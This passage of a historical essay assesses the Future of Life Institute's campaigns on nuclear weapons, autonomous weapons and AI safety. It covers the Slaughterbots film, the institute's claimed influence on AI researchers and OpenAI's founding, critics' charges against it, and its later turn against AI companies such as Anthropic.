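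In July, 122 countries voted for the treaty, with one against and one abstaining. No country with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations. ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. FLI played a supporting role, since it joined after governments had already agreed to negotiate.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) complained that the superpowers had far more nuclear weapons than deterrence required. This is an argument for smaller arsenals, and someone could accept it and still oppose a complete ban. FLI supported the treaty because it expected a ban to stigmatise the excess weapons.

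### Biotechnology, the news site and the podcast

FLI never developed a campaign on biotechnology. After the meeting with George Church and others in April 2015, it concluded that there were "interesting opportunities" for it in the field. Krakovna and Aguirre later held a dinner for synthetic biologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, and FLI endorsed other scientists' statement on dangerous pathogens, but it did little else on the subject. It found no partner in biotechnology comparable to PAX and ICAN, which already had nuclear policy campaigns that a small institute could join.

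FLI put more effort into reaching the public directly, mainly through its relaunched website. Its podcast began in 2015 with an episode on the Paris climate agreement and became monthly in autumn 2016. FLI and the historian Alex Wellerstein also made an online map of the 1,100 American nuclear targets from 1956. Visitors could choose a weapon and see what it would do to each target. The map had more than half a million visits by the end of 2016.

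In 2017 FLI published 113 articles on its site. The most popular article that year, with over 47,000 readers, was Eric Gastfriend's 2015 piece on the growing number of scientists. A general page on the benefits and risks of AI had over half a million readers.

### The first award and Slaughterbots

In October 2017 FLI gave its first Future of Life Award to Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who had refused to approve the launch of a nuclear weapon from his submarine during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The award honors people who did humanity a great service without proper recognition at the time. Arkhipov's daughter and grandson accepted the $50,000 prize in London. The award drew attention to accidental nuclear war without promoting a particular policy.

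FLI's next project was openly partisan. Russell was tired of newspapers illustrating autonomous weapons with the robot from the *Terminator* films, which made people think the problem was science fiction. He made the seven-minute drama *Slaughterbots* with money from FLI and a film company called Space Digital. In the film, a company head shows an audience a palm-sized drone that can recognise and kill a person, and unknown attackers then use such drones against politicians and students.

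Russell presented the film in November 2017 at an event alongside the UN talks, hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The Future of Life Institute reported about 60 million views across platforms within a few months. Some of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the company's presentation was real. The Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, and said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away.

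*Slaughterbots* was meant to frighten people, and CNN called it "the most nightmarish, dystopian film of 2017". This fit poorly with FLI's earlier approach, as Tegmark had put scaremongering first in his 2015 list of ill-informed views about AI. Russell could fairly reply that the danger was close and the technology mostly existed, but the film still relied on fear far more than the conferences had.

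### Open Philanthropy's reservations

When Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 for its work in 2016, it published several doubts about FLI's plans. FLI had brought attention and credibility to the risks of AI, but Open Philanthropy was not sure that other subjects needed the same. It also thought FLI's public writing so far was unlikely to improve press coverage.

Open Philanthropy had its strongest doubts about the nuclear campaign, whose budget included $45,000 for part-time student organisers at universities. It expected only a weak link between successful divestment and wider attitudes to nuclear policy. It still saw reasons to try, since few groups were working on the issue, FLI knew many prominent academics, and small victories might prepare FLI for more ambitious work.

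FLI could gather thousands of scientists' signatures on nuclear weapons, just as it had on AI. But scientists had been warning about nuclear weapons since 1945, and the subject was already respectable, unlike AI safety earlier. The main obstacle was that governments wanted to keep their arsenals, and more signatures did little to change that.

The divestment campaign won its first vote within months. Open Philanthropy had also wanted to know whether any universities or other investors would consider divesting, and FLI's annual reports for 2016 and 2017 do not name a university that did. FLI itself was gloomy about nuclear policy by the end of 2017, when Tegmark described a new arms race between the United States, Russia and North Korea. The comparison with land mines probably made stigma look more powerful than it was, because governments could give up land mines much more easily than their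 nuclear deterrent. Still, FLI went from a city council to the UN in a year, the kind of progression Open Philanthropy had hoped for.

The evidence on press coverage is weaker. FLI counted about 320 articles that referred to it in 2016 and 550 in 2017, but these figures measure the amount of coverage, while Open Philanthropy was worried about its quality. The best sign of improvement is Russell's account that stills from the film *Slaughterbots* gradually replaced the Terminator in articles about autonomous weapons.

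### Whether campaigning cost FLI its guests

There is little sign that the campaigns had hurt FLI's standing with AI researchers or companies by the end of 2017. Eighteen months after the weapons letter, senior industry figures still came to Asilomar. At least 90 per cent of the guests there supported a principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons, although the principle did not call for a ban. In 2017 more than 130 leaders of AI companies, including Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, signed another letter about these weapons, addressed to the UN. Walsh led that effort with FLI's support.

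This evidence is incomplete because researchers who stayed away from FLI over its politics would rarely have explained why. Those with military funding had the most reason to stay away, and some critics of the 2015 letter worked on military robots. *Slaughterbots* also came out too late in 2017 to affect FLI's relationships much that year.

FLI's choice of opponents probably protected it. FLI aimed its campaigns at governments and arms manufacturers, and asked AI companies to give up very little of what they were selling or planning to build. Many researchers already disliked the idea of their work being used to kill people, so FLI could take a side without dividing the people it most wanted to bring together.

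FLI also kept talking to its critics. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), criticised *Slaughterbots*, and Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark published a point-by-point response. In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre thanked them for a thoughtful article and welcomed the exchange. In late 2019 Tegmark brought supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons together at his house, where they considered a compromise that would ban only small autonomous weapons designed to kill people.

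## How far AI researchers and companies changed, and what the institute can be credited with

By the end of 2017, a professor of AI could work on safety without much embarrassment, which was far harder in 2013. Leading researchers had signed letters about it, the main machine learning conferences had held workshops on it, and people at DeepMind and OpenAI were publishing on it. But there is little sign that most AI researchers had come to fear human extinction, and the companies were competing harder to build more capable systems. FLI can take a good part of the credit for making safety work respectable, but its share in the other changes is smaller and harder to establish.

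No known survey put the same questions to AI researchers before and after the Puerto Rico conference, so any estimate depends on weaker evidence.

### How good the evidence is

FLI made the boldest claim about its own influence. In its report for 2015, Tegmark wrote that the institute had "helped the beneficial AI movement go mainstream". The report cited a *Washington Post* article by Joel Achenbach, published on 27 December. According to Conn's summary, Achenbach argued that the movement went mainstream in 2015.

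Achenbach made a rather different argument, at least in the shortened version that The Week reprinted as *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*. He wrote that Bostrom's concerns had gone mainstream and that nobody could attend a technology conference without hearing about them. He thought this was "as much a story about media relations" as about technology, and described Tegmark as driving the conversation even more than Bostrom did. But he also reported that, with a few exceptions, full-time AI researchers thought both men's fears were premature. Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's AI laboratory down the street from Tegmark's office, told him "It rarely comes up" when he asked whether she worried about superintelligent machines.

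The article is therefore good evidence that public discussion had changed and that Tegmark had a lot to do with it. But it is evidence against FLI's claim about the opinions of AI researchers. Public attention may have been brief. FLI counted well over 1,000 articles that mentioned its work in 2015 but only about 320 in 2016, although it may not have counted them the same way.

FLI also took credit for a workshop it could not have caused. Its report lists the first workshop on AI, ethics and society at the AAAI's annual meeting among the results of the Puerto Rico conference, the letters and the grants, and dates it to the spring. By Conn's account the workshop took place in January, the same month as the conference, so its organisers must have planned it earlier. Conn's own comparison is flawed because it compares the whole profession with the conference's 79 invited guests. She wrote that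 relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone had signed the letter by the end.

Open Philanthropy's impression that guests left Puerto Rico taking AI safety more seriously is better evidence, because its staff were there and were describing people who had shown no previous interest in the subject. But those staff already cared about AI safety, and Open Philanthropy went on to fund FLI. When it explained its 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy said it still wanted to know whether FLI's researchers had affected the discussions at major machine learning conferences.

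Signatures are weak evidence of changed minds, since the 2015 letter was so mild that a sceptic could sign it. The nearly 300 grant applications are slightly better evidence, because a proposal takes work, but academics apply for money on many subjects. The best evidence of this kind is the grantees' papers and workshops, which show that people spent time on safety, though some had worked on it before or merely described their existing work in new terms.

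Later recollections are mainly useful as evidence of the mood before FLI's first conference. Fortune (2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014". He remembered that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to build it. The story told at Asilomar, about a postdoctoral researcher and a professor who hid their interest in safety from each other, suggests a similar reluctance, but neither recollection shows what ended it.

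They also concern different taboos. Altman's contacts were nervous about saying that human-level AI was achievable, while the two academics were nervous about saying it might be dangerous. FLI worked mostly on the taboo about danger, and technical progress did much more to weaken the other.

### What else was changing minds

In the autumn of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed how well a neural network could recognise everyday objects in photographs. They then auctioned themselves to the large technology companies, and Google won with a bid of $44 million (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023, *Ego, fear and money*). In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, ten years earlier than most researchers had expected. Someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has little reason to study its dangers, so results like these would have increased interest in safety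 even if FLI had never existed.

The public warnings are harder to separate from FLI. The institute did not contribute to *Superintelligence*. But Hawking gave his spring 2014 warning in an article he wrote with Tegmark, Russell and Wilczek. Achenbach credits the article with getting everyone's attention after CNBC reported that AI could "end mankind". Musk's interest was older. About two years before FLI's founding, he told Hassabis over lunch that he planned to settle Mars so that humanity could escape disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind.

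DeepMind's founders were also concerned about safety before FLI existed. Yudkowsky had introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor. When Google and Facebook both tried to buy DeepMind, the founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. According to Metz and colleagues, Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google.

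The board achieved little. It first met on 14 August 2015, in a room beside Musk's office at his rocket company, SpaceX. Musk concluded that it was "basically bullshit", according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). So the leaders of at least one major company did not need FLI to persuade them that advanced AI could be dangerous, and FLI could not give them the means they needed to act on that belief inside a much larger business.

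### What would probably have happened without FLI

Particular decisions are easier to judge than a general change of mood, because their dates are known.

| Decision | Date | FLI's part | Without FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's founders attach safety conditions to its sale | By January 2014 | None | The same |
| Musk gives $10 million for AI safety research | January 2015 | Invited him to Puerto Rico, showed that researchers wanted the money and ran the competition | Probably some gift, but much less likely an open competition for academics |
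| Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a priority | March 2015 | Hosted its staff in Puerto Rico two months earlier | Probably the same, perhaps later |
| Three academics propose the NIPS symposium on AI and society | 2015 | Hosted all three in Puerto Rico, then co-sponsored the event | Probably something similar, since the idea came up among other researchers in December 2014 |
| Thomas Dietterich helps to organise a workshop on reliable machine learning | June 2016 | Invited him, then gave him a grant | Possible, since the subject was close to his earlier work |
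| Viktoriya Krakovna joins DeepMind to work on safety | By January 2017 | Introduced her to the company's leaders | Uncertain |

The last column is a matter of judgement, but the grants competition is the item least likely to have happened without FLI. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI and FHI each had a budget of about $1 million a year. The $2 million a year that FLI could award from Musk's gift was about equal to their combined budgets, and most of it went to universities that had never had such a source of money.

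The gap might not have lasted long. GiveWell had been discussing the subject informally for several years, and Open Philanthropy had the means to run a similar competition. FLI's largest effect may have been to bring forward funding for academic safety research, perhaps by one to three years, though this is a guess. That would still have been valuable, because researchers who started in 2015 could train students and publish before the field became crowded.

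FLI also shares the credit for the Puerto Rico conference. Ó hÉigeartaigh described it at the time as organised jointly by FLI and CSER and funded by "CSER's Jaan Tallinn", who had co-founded both. Most of the committee that planned the programme worked in AI and belonged to neither organisation. Recruiting them was FLI's job as convener, but the credit for the conference extends beyond FLI's five founders and its volunteers.

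The existing institutes were growing too. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) expanded by a third in 2016, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. Some of that growth may have depended on FLI, whose largest grant had gone to Bostrom's joint centre with Cambridge.

### The link to OpenAI

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and Ilya Sutskever as research director. Musk and Sutskever had both attended FLI's Puerto Rico conference eleven months earlier. Sutskever had spoken at FLI's dinner in San Francisco that June, and Musk sat on FLI's advisory board. These connections might suggest that FLI had brought the company's founders together.

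*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the best records, which are emails released through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI and others that the company published. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". On 24 June he proposed a laboratory of seven to ten people, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A board of Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide how to use the technology. Musk answered that night, "Agree on all".

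FLI's San Francisco dinner was five days later, so the plan cannot have originated there. The emails up to September 2016 do not mention FLI. Musk and Altman were preoccupied with DeepMind instead.

Musk gave a different account of OpenAI's origin in April 2026, when he told a jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" meaning someone who puts humans ahead of digital life, according to Fortune (2026). Metz and colleagues place the quarrel with Page, then Google's chief executive, at a party for Musk's birthday in July 2015. If they are right about the date, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan, so the insult may have strengthened his resolve but did not give him the idea.

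Other evidence from the case fits the emails better. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that documents filed before the trial showed Musk and Altman came together in 2015 because both wanted to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook.

Sutskever's recruitment is less clear. Altman said that people kept recommending Sutskever to him and that he "stalked" Sutskever at a conference. Fortune does not name the conference, but it was probably not one of FLI's, since Altman is not known to have attended any before Asilomar in 2017. *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk also played a key part in recruiting Sutskever. Musk and Sutskever had been at the same small conference, which may have made that easier, though neither is known to have said so.

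FLI did not claim a role in founding OpenAI. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) only reposted OpenAI's launch statement, and FLI's two reviews of 2015 do not mention the company. FLI took credit for a workshop it could not have caused, so it would be unlikely to keep quiet about helping to start a laboratory with $1 billion in pledges.

OpenAI would therefore almost certainly have existed without FLI. The institute may have made it a little easier for well-known researchers to join a company that talked openly about the dangers of AI, but the founders had other sources for those ideas. In January 2016, for example, someone whose name is redacted sent Musk a Slate Star Codex post on the dangers of giving advanced AI away. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that as they got closer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open".

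### The charge of neglecting present harms

Scholars of AI ethics and others who study the field from outside have objected that a small network with a few rich donors set the agenda, and that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Some AI researchers had similar doubts from the start. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) reported that many prominent researchers found his views implausible or a distraction from nearer problems. Boris Katz of MIT told Achenbach that the real trouble was "superstupid entities that make mistakes". Achenbach's own example was the 2010 crash, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points before it recovered.

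The criticism is largely right about the network. Four donors supplied at least three-quarters of FLI's contributions in 2015, and a third of its first grants went to organisations and projects its founders already knew. The grants also show what the network considered important. Apart from Heather Roff's work on weapons, six of the 37 grant titles concern regulation, finance, the economy, employment or responsible conduct. Those six grants came to $767,292, about 11 per cent of the total and roughly half of what Bostrom's centre received. None of the 37 titles mentions discrimination or privacy.

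It is less certain that FLI took anything away from work on present harms. Musk gave his money because he feared superintelligence, and there is no sign that he would otherwise have spent it on biased algorithms. FLI also used $200,000 of the grant money for a study by Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan on the threats AI poses to the financial system, which is close to Achenbach's example. The critics have a better case on press attention. Headlines about the end of mankind may well have crowded out duller and more immediate stories, although some of the same reports also raised questions about jobs and weapons.

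Impett objected to the reasoning in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. In *Prometheus Wired*, his review for the *New Left Review*, he grouped the book with "alarmist" ones and compared its argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it sensible to believe in God. Arguments of this form are suspect because a large enough imagined gain or loss can justify almost anything, however unlikely that gain or loss is.

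FLI's research priorities document had also argued from a small chance of human-level AI, but it asked only for a modest amount of research, which can be justified without infinite stakes. That chance no longer looks remote. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the AI company Anthropic stated in the filing for its 2026 stock market launch that its AI, Claude, writes over 90 per cent of the company's code, and that the company might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of progress by AI. These statements make it much harder to dismiss research on the subject as a bet on a fantasy, though they do not prove that a catastrophe is likely.

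### The charge of being too friendly with companies

People who do worry about extinction have made nearly the opposite complaint, that FLI helped the founders of AI companies look responsible while they raced to build the technology they were warning about. FLI invited these founders to help plan its conference and displayed their names on its letters.

The OpenAI emails show how quickly cooperation gave way to competition. On the day of the launch, Altman wrote that DeepMind was preparing "massive" counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits and had been "literally cornering people at NIPS". DeepMind's Shane Legg discussed safety at the same conference, in a symposium FLI co-sponsored. Two months later Musk, who was still FLI's largest donor, feared that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless it hired the best people in the world. In a discussion of the *OpenAI Email Archives* on Less Wrong,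 one reader blamed the world's increasing danger on "a couple of smart guys" who had failed to get their philosophy or their communication right.

FLI did not start this race, since Google had bought both Hinton's team and DeepMind before the institute launched. Companies that could spend that much hardly needed approval from a small group of volunteers. A more hostile FLI would also have attracted fewer guests to its events. In 2015 nobody could point to a system dangerous enough to justify stopping work, so a campaign against DeepMind would probably have failed and confirmed researchers' suspicion that the institute was "anti-AI".

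The complaint is more persuasive about what FLI left undone. FLI won the companies' goodwill when it might have asked for commitments in return, such as allowing outside inspection or publishing safety tests. The Asilomar principles contained no such commitments. The companies might have refused, but FLI would then at least have learned earlier how committed they were.

Metz and colleagues describe a paradox in which the people who say they are most worried about AI are among those most determined to build it. Many of them believed that they alone could be trusted with it. A conference that persuaded such a person that the danger was real could give them another reason to build it first. Altman reasoned this way in his first email to Musk, though there is no evidence that he got the idea from FLI.

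### From inviting companies to condemning them

FLI's later campaigns show how far its founders have moved from their 2015 strategy. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most advanced AI systems, as Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* records. Its October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

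The institute also changed its allies. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and several parents' and children's groups. No leading AI company is among the organisations listed. Many of the endorsers represent people whom AI affects now, so FLI is now allied with groups that have the concerns its early critics accused it of neglecting.

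In November 2026, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Tegmark and Aguirre signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Aguirre wrote that "its safety commitments are not worth the blogs they are posted on". The statement objects to the company's work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Tegmark accused the company's executives of wearing "two faces" by warning the public about extinction while telling investors that this work gave the company a competitive advantage.

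The dispute divides people who once belonged to the same small circle. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, reviewed grant proposals for FLI in 2015. Thomas Dietterich, who won one of those grants, and Nate Soares of MIRI both signed the statement against Anthropic. Stuart Russell testified for Musk's lawyers in the OpenAI trial and said the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, according to SecurityWeek.

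The Future of Life Institute (FLI) builds much of its case against Anthropic from the company's own warnings and promises. FLI could not make this accusation of hypocrisy against a company that had never spoken about the danger. Getting companies to acknowledge the risk publicly, as FLI tried to do from 2015, was therefore somewhat useful even where it did not change what they built.

The founders' recent remarks mostly explain why their early work stopped being enough, rather than judge it. Aguirre, for example, told Filan that the early campaigns had clashed less with the companies' aims. Tegmark, whom The Wall Street Journal profiled in January 2026, is credited in the headline of Zazoom's *Max Tegmark lancia l’allarme sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) with the view that Musk and Altman are prisoners of the same race, a more forgiving explanation than hypocrisy. If that is right, winning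 over the people who run the companies could never have been enough, because each of them would still expect the others to carry on.

In these statements, neither man calls the early conferences a mistake. The Future of Life Institute's website now opens with the slogan "Fighting for a human future", but the institute still describes itself there as best known for the Asilomar principles.
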